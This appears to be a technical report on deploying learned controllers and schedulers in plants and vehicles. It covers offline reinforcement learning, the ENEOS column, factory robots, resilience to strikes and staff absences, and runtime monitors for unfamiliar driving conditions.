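On the reactor, HOFLON reduced the concentration error by 16% compared with the PI controllers and halved the temperature error. On the paper machine, it tracked ash and moisture better, but its error in weight was 39% higher. Durkin and colleagues attribute the higher error to how they prioritized the goals, and a mill with strict limits on weight would need to change those priorities. They also report higher total rewards for HOFLON, but the published reward figures are identical for the two plants, so at least one set is probably a misprint.

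According to the HOFLON paper, HOFLON outperformed the best run in the historical data. None of that data came from human operators. The reactor data came from proportional-integral (PI) controllers whose settings the team had multiplied by random factors between 0.3 and 1, so most were weaker than the base tuning. The team also didn't compare HOFLON with model predictive control (MPC), a serious competitor. According to the paper, MPC projects at polyethylene plants have made transitions 25–50% faster.

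The evidence has a bigger gap for a site with unfamiliar conditions. The test runs had the same range of starting conditions and sensor noise as the training runs, so they do not show how HOFLON would handle new feedstock or a worn valve. The amount of data may also be unrealistic. A plant that starts up four times a year would need 25 years to record 100 start-ups, though a paper mill changes grade far more often.

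Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the solver took about a quarter of a second on a laptop and the reactor needed a decision every 30 minutes. Choosing the penalties is harder, because a real plant offers little opportunity to try several values. The distance penalty was 0.08 for the reactor and 0.45 for the paper machine.

The distance penalty also cannot switch the controller off. If the feedstock is unfamiliar, every action may be far from the data, and the solver still returns the one with the highest score. The plant needs a separate check that can take the controller out of service.

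### Convex action correction

Another option is to leave the learned policy unchanged and adjust each action just before the plant receives it. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, train a second model to predict the distance of concentration and temperature from their targets. They constrain the model so that, in any given state, the predicted distance is convex in the action, meaning that its graph is bowl-shaped and has no false low points where a search for the best action could get stuck.

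At each step the policy proposes an action, the software calculates the slope of the cost there, and it moves the action a little way downhill:

corrected action = proposed action − η × slope,

where η sets the size of the move. Suppose the cost is (a − 6)² and the policy proposes a = 3. The cost is 9 and the slope is −6. With η = 0.1 the corrected action is 3.6 and the cost falls to about 5.8. With η = 1.2 the action jumps to 10.2 and the cost rises to 17.6. Convexity gives the right direction, but engineers still have to choose a suitable step.

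The team tested the correction on a similar simulated reactor during a start-up and two grade changes. A score of 0 matches the worst PI run in the logs, and a score of 100 matches the best.

| Controller | Start-up | Grade change to a hotter setpoint | Grade change to a cooler setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI controllers in the logs | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Imitation, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
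| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

Imitation did worst on the change to a cooler setpoint because most of the logged controllers had been slow there and the policy copied them. The correction fixed this but caused some overshoot. For implicit Q-learning, the correction hardly changed the averages, but the worst start-up improved from 72.7 to 81.1. A plant manager might well accept a slightly lower average for that improvement.

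Implicit Q-learning came close to the best logged start-up in this study, but in the HOFLON tests it tracked concentration worse than the average PI controller. The two studies used different reward formulas, inputs and types of model, so their scores are not comparable. Even so, HOFLON's advantage may come partly from being compared with a weak version of implicit Q-learning.

An ordinary neural network predicted the cost much more accurately than the convex one, with an average error of 0.47 against 2.20, but gave worse corrections. The corrections depend on the models' slopes, and for the coolant temperature the two models' slopes often had opposite signs. A buyer who compared only prediction accuracy would therefore have chosen the wrong model.

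The method guarantees less than the word "safe" in the paper's title suggests. The cost measures distance from the targets, not danger, and the cost model was trained on the same logs as the policy. Convexity ensures that the modeled cost has a single minimum, but not that the minimum is in the right place. In this reactor, the reaction runs away at about 365 K, only 10 K above the hotter setpoint. A real reactor would still need an interlock, a hard-wired or separately programmed safeguard that blocks a dangerous state whatever the controller commands.

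### The ENEOS distillation column

The best-documented industrial case here used a simulator instead. ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber at Yokkaichi in Japan and purifies butadiene, one of the rubber's ingredients, in a distillation column. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The company had tried and failed to automate the job with its existing control system.

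In August 2020 the company began a trial with Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control equipment. Yokogawa had developed the learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. According to Yokogawa (2022), the algorithm can produce a control policy from a limited number of trials. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes the stages.

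The team first built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller in that simulator. Engineers then reviewed the controller's actions and sent it back for more training if they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months the controller only recommended settings. Operators looked at each recommendation and typed the settings they accepted into the plant's control system.

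The controller set the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Rule-based limits restricted its commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control at any time.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. In the advisory stage, operators can reject recommendations that seem strange, so the record from that stage contains only the results of settings that a person found acceptable. As with driver assistance, a good supervised record is therefore weak evidence that the system will work well unsupervised. The team could have learned more by also recording each rejected setting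 and running it in the simulator.

After a maintenance shutdown, a revised model took over in April 2022. Over the following year, it kept working through daily changes in feedstock and a seasonal temperature range of about 40°C. The companies officially adopted the system after this field test of almost a year (Yokogawa, 2023), and it has now been in use for more than four years. The controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the plant's goal is 2%.

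All of this information comes from the companies. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article, which reports a talk by an ENEOS manager at Yokogawa's conference. The manager said the controller cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual operation and had caused no problems in four years. Neither that article nor Yokogawa's customer story explains how the comparison allowed for weather, feedstock or output. Alternating weeks of manual and automatic control would have given a fairer figure.

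The controller's four good years on one column rule out frequent problems, but they do not support the staff's description of it as 100% reliable. If problems occurred at random, on average once every 16 months, the chance of seeing none in four years would be e⁻³, or about 5%.

Published successes cannot show how often such projects fail, because companies have little reason to announce a trial they gave up. Durkin and colleagues say that reinforcement learning is rarely deployed in practice in these settings. A prospective buyer should ask the vendor for a list of every site that has installed the controller, including any that later switched it off, and talk to operators at some of them.

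ENEOS deliberately chose a process that conventional control had not solved and left working PID loops alone, so its project was a weak test of the sceptics' doubts. That choice was probably the most important decision in the project, because the benefit was larger on such a process and operators who had adjusted the valves by hand could do so again.

The case also affects the choice between training from logs and training in a simulator. Durkin and colleagues prefer logs because accurate simulators are expensive and never match the plant exactly. But in a simulator the algorithm can try the setting it wrongly valued at 18, receive 2 and correct its estimate, provided that the simulator is right about that setting. A simulator was evidently affordable for one column with two valves, but logs may be the only option for a process start-up that nobody can model well.

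### Handing over in stages

Another plant could follow much the same order as ENEOS. It could also add the tests that Durkin and colleagues suggest, first on archived runs and then in live shadow trials, in which the controller calculates settings that nobody applies.

| Stage | Who sets the valves | What to check before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Archived runs | Nobody; the data are old | Proposed settings stay near the logged ones, or engineers can explain the difference |
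| Shadow trial | Existing controller or operator | No proposal would have broken a limit, including during upsets |
| Advice | Operator, after reading the proposal | Accepted settings work; engineers have examined the rejected ones |
| Limited control | Learned controller, within a narrow range | Product stays in specification; operators have practised switching back |
| Routine control | Learned controller, within wider limits | Results hold through a change of season, a new feedstock and a restart |

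A shadow trial is an inexpensive way to reveal wild proposals, but it cannot show what the proposed settings would have done, since the plant responds only to the settings it receives. No accepted threshold exists for how far a proposal may differ from the operator's choice, which Durkin and colleagues call an open problem. A plant has to set its own limit in advance, or the team will be tempted to excuse each large difference as it comes up.

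In the limited stage, the rules should restrict both the range of each setting and how fast it can change. For example, a valve might stay between 40% and 60% open and move by at most two percentage points per step. Starting from 50%, even the worst command would need five steps to reach the edge of the range, which gives an operator five minutes to notice if there is one step per minute.

These limits protect the plant only if they don't fail along with the controller. If one level sensor supplies both the learned controller and the high-level interlock, a drifting reading makes both fail, so the interlock needs its own sensor. The idle PID controller should also track the current valve position, because otherwise the valve may jump when the operator switches back to conventional control.

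### Robots on production lines

A robot that picks parts makes separate attempts, so a line can set a failed one aside, which a distillation column cannot do. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest robot model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, a humanoid robot from the firm Apptronik used the model on working Mercedes-Benz lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, while a second model kept track of the overall job. The reported success rate was 96%.

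Google DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and did not disclose the number of attempts, the trial's length or the pace of the line. The precision of the measured success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 80% to nearly 100%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the interval would be about 95–97%.

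The effect of a 96% success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. Suppose a line needs a container of ten brackets every minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift. If 96% is the rate for whole containers, about 19 per shift will be wrong, or one every 25 minutes. If it is the rate for single brackets and the errors are independent, only 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66% of the containers will be right, and more than 160 per shift will be wrong.

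Even in the better case, handling the other 4% of containers takes equipment and staff. A dropped bracket is easy to notice, but a wrong bracket in the right slot may reach assembly unnoticed. If a camera or scale catches 95% of the bad containers, the ones it misses amount to 0.2% of all containers, or about one per shift. If a worker needs three minutes to correct each container caught, the corrections take nearly an hour per shift. The line also needs at least three finished containers in reserve to keep moving during a repair, and the robot must stop when the worker reaches in.

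Letting the robot try again could reduce the failure rate to 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%, if the robot notices its failures and the second attempt is independent of the first. Often it won't be independent, because a bracket wedged in the corner of the bin is just as hard to grip the second time. A delivery of tangled or oily brackets could also cause a run of failures that uses up the reserve.

The 96% success rate doesn't carry over to other jobs on the same line. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in Google DeepMind's tests, the new model succeeded 93% of the time at closing a toolbox lid, 75% at taking down a hanging cup and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The older model had scored 0% on both the lid and the dustpan, so such figures go out of date quickly.

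Small changes in the layout of a workstation can also make a robot fail more often. With the previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, a humanoid picked things up successfully 76.3% of the time from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. A factory that moves its parts bins from a shelf to the floor should measure the success rate again before relying on the robot.

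## Preparing factory systems for strikes, absences and supply interruptions

A factory that uses a learned controller still depends on its workers in three ways. Scheduling software counts them as capacity, so if the roster lists four people at a station, the software releases enough work for four. The controller often learned from data on their past decisions. They also take over when the automation fails.

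A strike or a flu outbreak can, in one evening, make a factory's staffing data wrong, create conditions that are rare in its controller's logs, and remove the operators who would take over. Suppose half the night shift at a paper mill walks out. Nobody has changed the roster, so the scheduler keeps releasing work for a full crew. The controller's logs come from fully staffed shifts and contain few examples of a machine standing idle for an hour until someone clears a paper break. If the controller's settings start to go wrong, the operator who would normally switch to manual control has joined the walkout.

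Factories can also lose operators' knowledge gradually, as operators retire. Durkin and colleagues note that this knowledge is hard to write down. Even in paper mills with automated grade changes, experienced operators check the software's quality estimates, step in during upsets and adjust settings between grades. A log records the setting an operator chose, but usually not the smell or noise that prompted it. If the process changes after those operators have left, nobody may be able to produce good new examples.

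### Strikes at automated plants

On 23 April 2026, workers at Samsung Electronics attended a pay rally in South Korea, and many then skipped the night shift. Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (2026) reports that, by the union's figures, output on that shift fell by 58% for foundry chips, which Samsung makes for other firms, and by 18% for memory chips. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, the figures measure how many wafers (the silicon discs that become chips) moved through the lines, and the number on one foundry line fell by 74.3%. The lines could process delayed wafers later, so the loss of finished chips may have been smaller. The union also had a reason to publicise a large number.

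Saleem, in *Samsung Braces For Unprecedented Chaos After Union Rally*, describes the memory plants as highly mechanised and the foundry lines as more labour-intensive. That may explain the difference, or more foundry workers may have gone to the rally. Either way, the more automated memory plants still lost nearly a fifth of their output in one night.

The company's previous strike, in July 2024, would have been a poor guide. The union counted 6,540 strikers at a rally, but the chip lines ran smoothly, according to the Korean news outlet Asiae. A model fitted to data from that strike would have predicted almost no effect in 2026.

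The union next announced an 18-day strike from 21 May. Fortune (2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate of more than 4 trillion won in lost revenue, while the prime minister spoke of up to 100 trillion won in damage to the whole economy. Samsung began a "warm-down" (fnnews, *Some Production Lines Begin 'Warm-Down' Ahead of Strike*, 2026), feeding fewer new wafers into some lines and slowing each process, because an abrupt stop can damage wafers partway through hundreds of steps. On 20 May the two sides reached a tentative deal and the union suspended the strike (김, *최승호 삼성전자 초기업노조위원장 "총파업 유보…노사관계 안정화 최선*, 2026), so nobody knows how well the warm-down would have worked.

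Workers at Samsung Biologics, which makes drugs for other companies, went on strike from 1 to 5 May and afterwards refused overtime and holiday shifts. *Court curbs Samsung Biologics union's second strike, expanding ban to 9 processes* (Kim, 2026) cites a broker's estimate of about 150 billion won in lost sales from the five days.

These reports show that automated plants can lose a lot of output when people leave, but none of them attributes the losses to a learned controller or shows how a learned scheduler behaves during a strike. Evidence on that has to come from simulations and from reasoning about such software's inputs.

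### A line that is two workers short

A hypothetical production line has three stations in series, each with four workers who can each handle 10 units an hour, so the line can make 40 units an hour. Two workers leave station two, but the roster still lists them.

The scheduler keeps releasing 40 units an hour, but station two now handles only 20, so the queue in front of it grows by 20 an hour and reaches 80 after four hours. A unit that joins then will wait another four hours, which may be too long for wet paint or a chilled ingredient. If the scheduler released only 20 an hour, the line would finish the same 80 units in the first four hours without building up this queue.

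A supervisor who knows about the absence can move one cross-trained worker to station two from station one or three. Station two and the station that gave up the worker can then each handle 30 units an hour. Releasing 30 units an hour keeps the queue from growing and yields 120 units in four hours instead of 80. Moving a second worker, from the other full station, doesn't raise output further, because station two would be back at 40 an hour but its neighbours would both be at 30. Even if the ten remaining workers could divide their time perfectly, the line could not exceed 10 × 10 / 3 ≈ 33 units an hour.

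The queue can also remain after the absence ends. If nobody acts for four hours and the two workers then return, station two handles 40 units an hour again, but the queue stays at 80 units as long as the scheduler keeps releasing 40 an hour. The scheduler has to cut releases to 30 an hour to clear the queue within an eight-hour shift.

### The planning failures of 2020

Planning software had a much larger version of this problem in the spring of 2020. Households stocked up on toilet paper and flour, while restaurants and offices closed. Forecasting models had learned from years when sales in the same week of March were ordinary. The same date, price and recent sales now corresponded to a different level of demand, a change called concept shift.

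A simple example shows why the forecasts were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Suppose a shop adjusts its weekly forecast by 30% of the latest error. Sales are steady at 100 a week, jump to 200 for three weeks, then drop to 80 because customers have stocked up. The forecasts for the three busy weeks are 100, 130 and 151, so the shop runs short each time. The forecast for the fourth week is about 166, more than twice what the shop will sell.

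Carmakers also ran into trouble when they cut orders by hand. They cancelled chip orders when their sales fell, and by the time sales recovered later in the year, chipmakers had committed much of that capacity to electronics firms. Car plants then lost production for lack of parts. Even a model that forecast car demand perfectly would have failed without information about chipmakers' capacity.

Researchers have since built schedulers that expect interruptions. Some train on simulated breakdowns, while others replan when something changes. *Learning-Guided Rolling Horizon Optimization for Long-Horizon Flexible Job-Shop Scheduling* (2025) describes a scheduler of the second kind, which solves the next part of the plan again whenever a machine breaks or returns. It uses an updated list of available machines and postpones jobs that have no working machine. Its learned component predicts which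 earlier assignments can stay as they are, so the solver has less to recalculate. All of this assumes that a person or sensor promptly reports the breakdown.

### Learned schedulers against simple rules

Many factories choose the next job by a dispatching rule, such as "take the job with the shortest next step". A learned scheduler needs to do better than such rules during disruptions, because a rule costs almost nothing and a supervisor can apply it on paper.

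*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) presents PetriRL, a scheduler trained in a simulator where machines broke down at random and tested on the same kind of breakdown. When a machine stopped, the simulator removed it from the scheduler's permitted choices, and a half-finished job resumed after the repair. The researchers compared PetriRL with 12 dispatching rules over 100 runs per setting, giving every method the same sequence of breakdowns. The table shows the average time to finish all jobs, in simulated time steps.

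| Jobs × machines | Average of 12 rules | Best rule | PetriRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 small problems | 87.5 | 85.5 | 84.8 |
| 15 × 15 | 1,580 | 1,562 | 1,545 |
| 30 × 20 | 2,717 | 2,695 | 2,691 |
| 50 × 15 | 3,659 | 3,575 | 3,627 |
| 100 × 20 | 6,321 | 6,268 | 6,297 |

The paper reports that PetriRL beat the average rule by 3.0% on the small problems and 1.1% on the large ones. A factory would use its best rule, though, which it could find by running all 12 in a simulator overnight. Choosing the best rule for each of the eight large problem sizes gives a mean of about 3,000 steps, compared with 3,002 for PetriRL. When jobs also arrived at random times, PetriRL finished about 2% sooner than the rules on average, but the researchers tested this only on three small problem sizes.

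Learning had a clearer advantage in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026), which used a simulation based on a real coating plant, with random breakdowns and varying workloads. The better learned scheduler averaged 31.7 in setup time per product, compared with 40.2 for the best rule on that measure. It also left the fewest products unfinished, 54 compared with 57 for the best rule, and met due dates about as well as the better rules. A second learned scheduler, trained with a different algorithm, deviated least from due dates but left 145 products unfinished. Because learned schedulers can differ this much, a buyer needs results for the particular one on sale.

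The coating study also reports that when the machine that treats blue products fails, the plant's human controllers act before a queue forms by stopping the powder stations from making more blue products. The study says that further research must show whether a learned scheduler can match this.

Other results are similarly mixed. In *BOLT* (2026), the best pair of dispatching rules beat the learned policy in three settings, including one where a single vehicle had to serve 80 modules. A new type of station requires retraining, which takes 3.4 hours on a graphics processor and needs someone at work to do it. *A Negotiation-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Scheduling* (2025) reports that its scheduler was competitive with traditional rules, but breakdowns made its results vary considerably. A plant manager may care more about avoiding an occasional very bad day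 than about a slightly better average.

These tests mostly disrupt machines, deliveries and orders. Missing workers are a different problem because a station with half its crew still runs, but more slowly. PetriRL can remove a broken machine from its choices, but station two in the example would remain available at its old speed. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which trains a scheduler offline, reports that its scheduler cannot account for limits its model leaves out, including workforce constraints and material availability.

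### What cross-training is worth

*SkillChain-Gym* (Sanoja, 2026) does remove workers, though it compares hand-written rules rather than policies learned from data. Its simulated factory has four workers, two products and three skills. Workers can't produce while they train, and their skills fade without practice. In the absence test, the only two workers with one of the skills are away for eight of the 60 shifts. The table gives total costs, averaged over 20 runs. Late orders account for most of the cost of a bad policy.

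| Policy | Nobody absent | Early absence | Midway absence | Late absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15,757 | 24,520 | 35,180 | 17,029 |
| Train when a shortage appears | 1,893 | 7,252 | 6,832 | 7,143 |
| Cross-train in the first five shifts | 3,362 | 7,075 | 6,152 | 5,857 |

Any training was far better than none. Cross-training in advance did best when people were absent, but it cost 1,469 more than training on demand when nobody was. It saved between 177 and 1,286 in the absence tests. Even with the largest saving, it pays on average only if the chance of such an absence within 60 shifts is above

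1,469 / (1,469 + 1,286) ≈ 53%.

A plant where one late order means a spoiled batch or a lost customer would get a different answer, so it should run the same calculation with its own costs.

Sanoja recommends a lean training plan for absences, but he reports absence results only for the 80-hour plan. The published tests of shorter plans cover only the launch of a new product, either announced or as a surprise. The 40-hour plan might give little protection against a late absence, because the backups for the absent workers' skill lose their certification before the 60 shifts are over. At his forgetting rate of 0.5% per shift, a worker trained to a level of 0.7 falls below the required 0.6 after 31 shifts. Those rates are invented, but real certificates lapse too, and a two-year-old cross-training list may name people who can no longer do the job.

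Spare capacity also mattered. After the surprise launch, one responsive policy brought the backlog back down in only 3 of 50 runs when labour capacity exactly matched demand, but in 49 when each shift had two hours more than the 30 that demand required. As with the queue of 80 units, a line that needs all its capacity for new orders cannot clear a backlog.

### Attendance data and a rule for slowing down

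The cheapest preparation is to give the scheduler a count, updated during the shift, of the workers signed in at each station who hold a valid certificate for it. The count doesn't need to include names, which may make workers more willing to accept it. If the sign-in system fails, a supervisor should count the workers. Until that is done, the scheduler should assume the minimum crew, because assuming the full roster causes work to queue at understaffed stations.

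The release rule for the example line can be very simple:

release rate = min(10n₁, 10n₂, 10n₃, s),

where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the workers present at the three stations and s is the number of units per hour for which parts are arriving. With four, three and three workers and plenty of parts, it gives 30. If a late lorry cuts the supply to 25, it gives 25. Where a queue already exists, the scheduler should release less until the queue is gone.

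The plant also needs a minimum flow below which it shuts down completely, because a dryer may scorch the product or a pump may run dry if the flow drops too far. Engineers should write down that minimum, how long a controlled shutdown takes and how many people it requires. If a shutdown takes six people three hours, the plant has to begin while six are still there. Samsung started its warm-down a day before the planned strike. A walkout without notice would not allow that lead time, so the shift supervisor needs the authority to start a shutdown without waiting for a manager.

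### Minimum staffing and manual operation

Ordinary absence rates can make a small reserve of qualified staff look safe. Suppose manual operation takes two qualified people, the shift has four, and each is absent 5% of the time. If absences are independent, the chance that fewer than two turn up is about 1 in 2,000. If each has a 50% chance of joining a strike, that chance rises to 31%. Having eight qualified people on the shift instead of four would reduce it to 3.5%. But colleagues usually decide together whether to strike, so the real risk could be much higher than either strike figure.

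A plant therefore cannot rely on numbers alone and should agree in advance who stays for safety work. For the planned strike in May, Samsung estimated that it needed 7,087 people a day, 2,396 for safety duties and 4,691 for security work, which included preventing products from deteriorating. AP (2026) reports that a court had ordered the union to keep certain staffing levels to protect facilities and materials and ensure safe operations. Courts elsewhere may not issue such orders, and a court order does not help when workers are absent with flu.

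The people who stay must also be able to run the process by hand. At ENEOS, operators who had adjusted the column's valves manually could go back to doing so, but someone hired after a learned controller took over may never have done it. Regular manual shifts maintain operators' skills and test whether the written procedure still matches the equipment. They also produce new records of human decisions, which the plant can use if it has to retrain the controller.

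Managers and temporary staff often fill in during a strike, and the plant should label the logs from that period. Otherwise engineers may later train the controller on improvised settings as if they were normal practice. Orders from the weeks before a strike also need a label, because customers may buy early. The plant should keep these records, since they are rare examples of operation under stress, but engineers should decide deliberately how to use them.

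### Disruption drills

*SLAB* (2026), a study of scheduling in factories that make modules for prefabricated buildings, uses a test that other plants could copy. The simulation commits 40% of the planned operations and then introduces one disruption, such as a delay to a module's next operation, a stoppage at the busiest station or an urgent order. The learned scheduler and three dispatching rules all continue from the same disrupted state and may change any operation not yet committed. *SLAB* also repeats the stoppage with outages of 8 and 24 hours.

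A plant preparing for a strike should add missing people to that list. For the example line, the drill could be:

1. Remove two workers from station two in the simulator, first with correct attendance data and then with the old roster.
2. Compare the learned scheduler with the plant's best dispatching rule on output, longest queue and spoiled units.
3. Repeat with a late delivery at the same time, since a strike at a port or supplier can cause both problems.
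4. On a quiet day, have the minimum crew switch the real line to manual control, slow it and shut it down.

If the scheduler does much worse with the old roster, the attendance feed needs a backup. If the dispatching rule performs better than the scheduler, the plant should switch to it whenever staffing falls below the tested level. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* similarly advises keeping a workable fallback policy and monitoring machine availability and job mix for changes that may require retraining.

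### Automation as a way to keep running during a dispute

Any measure that helps a plant cope without some of its workers also weakens a strike. Korean unions have noticed this, and unions across the country have been demanding job protections against AI along with larger bonuses (The Straits Times, 2026, *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea*). At Hyundai, 92% of workers voted to authorise a strike and demanded a veto over factory robots (Stan, 2026, *Hyundai robot strike*). In August they began a three-day partial strike of four hours a day (Williams, 2026, *Hyundai strike*). The strike was also over pay, bonuses and the retirement age. The company settled later that month.

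*Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) presents Samsung's plan for unmanned chip plants as a response to the union's bargaining power. That is one journalist's reading, but workers at other companies can easily draw the same conclusion about their own employers' automation plans.

Employers can argue for keeping a plant running during a strike because a stoppage also hurts customers and suppliers, and an abrupt one can destroy material and endanger people. The safety argument is sound, but it justifies only enough automation and staff to keep the plant safe. Maintaining normal output is a commercial aim, and a small crew that attempts it may take more risk than a full crew would.

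The Samsung Biologics case shows how hard it can be to draw that line. A court first barred strikes in three production processes. In October, an appeal court extended the ban to all nine that management had requested, which effectively blocked a planned three-week strike. The union is contesting the ruling. Some of those processes may be unsafe or very wasteful to interrupt, but a ban that covers nearly every process leaves workers little ability to strike.

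It would be better to agree on the list before a dispute. For each task, the list would include the damage an interruption would cause and the number of people needed to prevent it. The agreement could also specify whether the learned controller may run the plant at normal output during a strike or only bring it to a safe stop. This also benefits the firm, because engineers depend on operators to explain unusual settings and report bad ones, and operators will be less willing to help if they expect the controller to replace them in the next strike.

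## Detecting unfamiliar conditions during operation

Road surveys, tests before launch and staffing plans cover conditions that somebody anticipated. Unanticipated conditions will also occur, so the machine also needs a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the operator can still rely on the controller. The monitor computes a score from some input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

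| Monitor | Input | Calculation | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD limits | Position, speed, weather sensors, route data | Compare each value with its stated limit | Conditions that nobody listed or no sensor measures |
| Sensor health | Raw images, lidar returns, self-tests | Estimate dirt, blur, noise or missing returns | A clear view of something the model cannot handle |
| Distance from training data | Images, recorded movements or the model's internal features | Measure how unlike the training examples they are | Dangerous scenes that look ordinary |
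| Uncertainty or disagreement | Several models' outputs, or repeated outputs from one | Measure their spread | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Predicted error | The controller's outputs or internal state | Apply a second model, trained on past errors | Errors unlike those past ones |
| Slow drift | Plant readings and valve settings | Compare a running average with normal operation | Changes that no instrument registers |

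### Stated limits and dirty lenses

A check of ODD limits consists of explicit rules, so engineers can verify it line by line. However, a value that hovers around its limit can make the vehicle repeatedly leave and re-enter its ODD. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a system that requires humidity below 90% on a day when humidity is roughly 90%. Setting one limit for leaving the ODD and a stricter one for re-entering it solves this problem. The delivery van, for example, could give up automated steering at 2.5 mm of rain per hour and resume it only after ten minutes below 2 mm per hour.

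Sensor faults can develop slowly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists dust that leaves fixed dark spots on a camera's image sensor, and salt and humidity that corrode housing seals. It also lists dark materials that reflect too little laser light for lidar to detect. In that case the lidar is working properly, so a self-test would find nothing wrong.

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a small network to estimate the severity of 12 kinds of degradation from a single camera image. A health score combines them:

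H = (1 − s₁)^k₁ × (1 − s₂)^k₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^k₁₂,

where each s is a severity from 0 to 1 and each k reflects how dangerous that degradation is. A partly blocked lens with a severity of 0.3 and k = 1.84 gives 0.7^1.84 ≈ 0.52, which counts as critical because it is below 0.6. Darkened corners of the same severity, with k = 0.77, give 0.76, which counts only as degraded. Because the formula multiplies, eleven healthy values cannot average away one serious fault.

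As the test images got worse, the score crossed its warning threshold well before an object detector failed, on average 0.47 earlier on the severity scale. Because that lead is measured in severity rather than time, the warning helps when grime builds up over a week but may not come before a splash of mud covers the lens between two frames. The detector's own confidence is a poor substitute for a health check because it can stay high on a badly degraded image.

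### What an AUROC measures

Researchers usually rate monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two hazardous moments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The hazardous moment scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

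An AUROC summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds, so it does not give the number of false alarms at the threshold an operator chooses. Some monitors are scored on detecting scenes from a new city and others on detecting the controller's mistakes, and AUROCs for these two tasks are not comparable.

### A detector for new cities and bad weather

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, built a monitor for models that predict where other road users will go. The true future is not available when the model makes its prediction, so the monitor predicts part of the past instead:

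1. It splits the last few seconds of a road user's movement into two halves.
2. The existing model's encoder, which stays unchanged, processes the first half.
3. An added decoder predicts the second half, and the software compares the prediction with what happened.
4. The software calculates the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the input of the decoder's last layer, meaning how steeply the loss would change if that input changed. The length of this gradient is the score.

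The test recordings included two cities absent from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, as well as rain, sleet and snow. The method achieved an AUROC of 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method. Using the loss itself as the score gave an AUROC of only about 51%.

A simplified case shows how one prediction can have a lower loss than another but a larger gradient. Suppose the decoder predicts a position with standard deviation σ and misses by e. Apart from a constant, the loss is e²/(2σ²) + ln σ, and its gradient with respect to the predicted position is e/σ². A 1 m miss with σ = 1 m gives a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of 1. A 0.2 m miss with σ = 0.2 m gives a lower loss, −1.1, but a gradient of 5. The gradient therefore grows much faster with error when the prediction is confident.

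In a driving simulator, De Vita and colleagues used the score to distinguish 1,000 safe runs from 1,000 that were one second from a collision. The AUROC was 99.9% for merging, 96.1% at an intersection and 95.8% at a roundabout. The calculation took 3–4 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, though, a car covers 14 metres in one second, about its braking distance on a dry road.

The real-world result, an AUROC of 71%, is much weaker. The familiar scene gets the higher score in 29% of pairs. In another test, the team removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and got AUROCs of 70–79%, but the unfamiliar movements often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones. An alarm set to go off at high scores would miss those movements. De Vita and colleagues attribute the smaller gradients to the model being poorly trained on the reduced data. In the simplified case, a less certain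 prediction has a larger σ and so a smaller gradient, which may also explain the result. Before using this monitor, an operator should check on local recordings whether high or low scores indicate unfamiliar conditions.

### Does a monitor need the model's internal state?

A monitor can predict a controller's errors from the controller's internal state, its outputs or both. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared these options for two systems. LaneSegNet builds a lane map from camera images, and a map counted as a failure if its lanes were off by more than 0.5 m on average. VAD is an end-to-end planner, and a plan counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's path. For VAD, the outputs-only monitor also received the car's own motion and the driving command, such as "turn left".

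| Failure to predict | AUROC, internal state | AUROC, outputs | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate lane map | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Plan far from the human's path | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Plan touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

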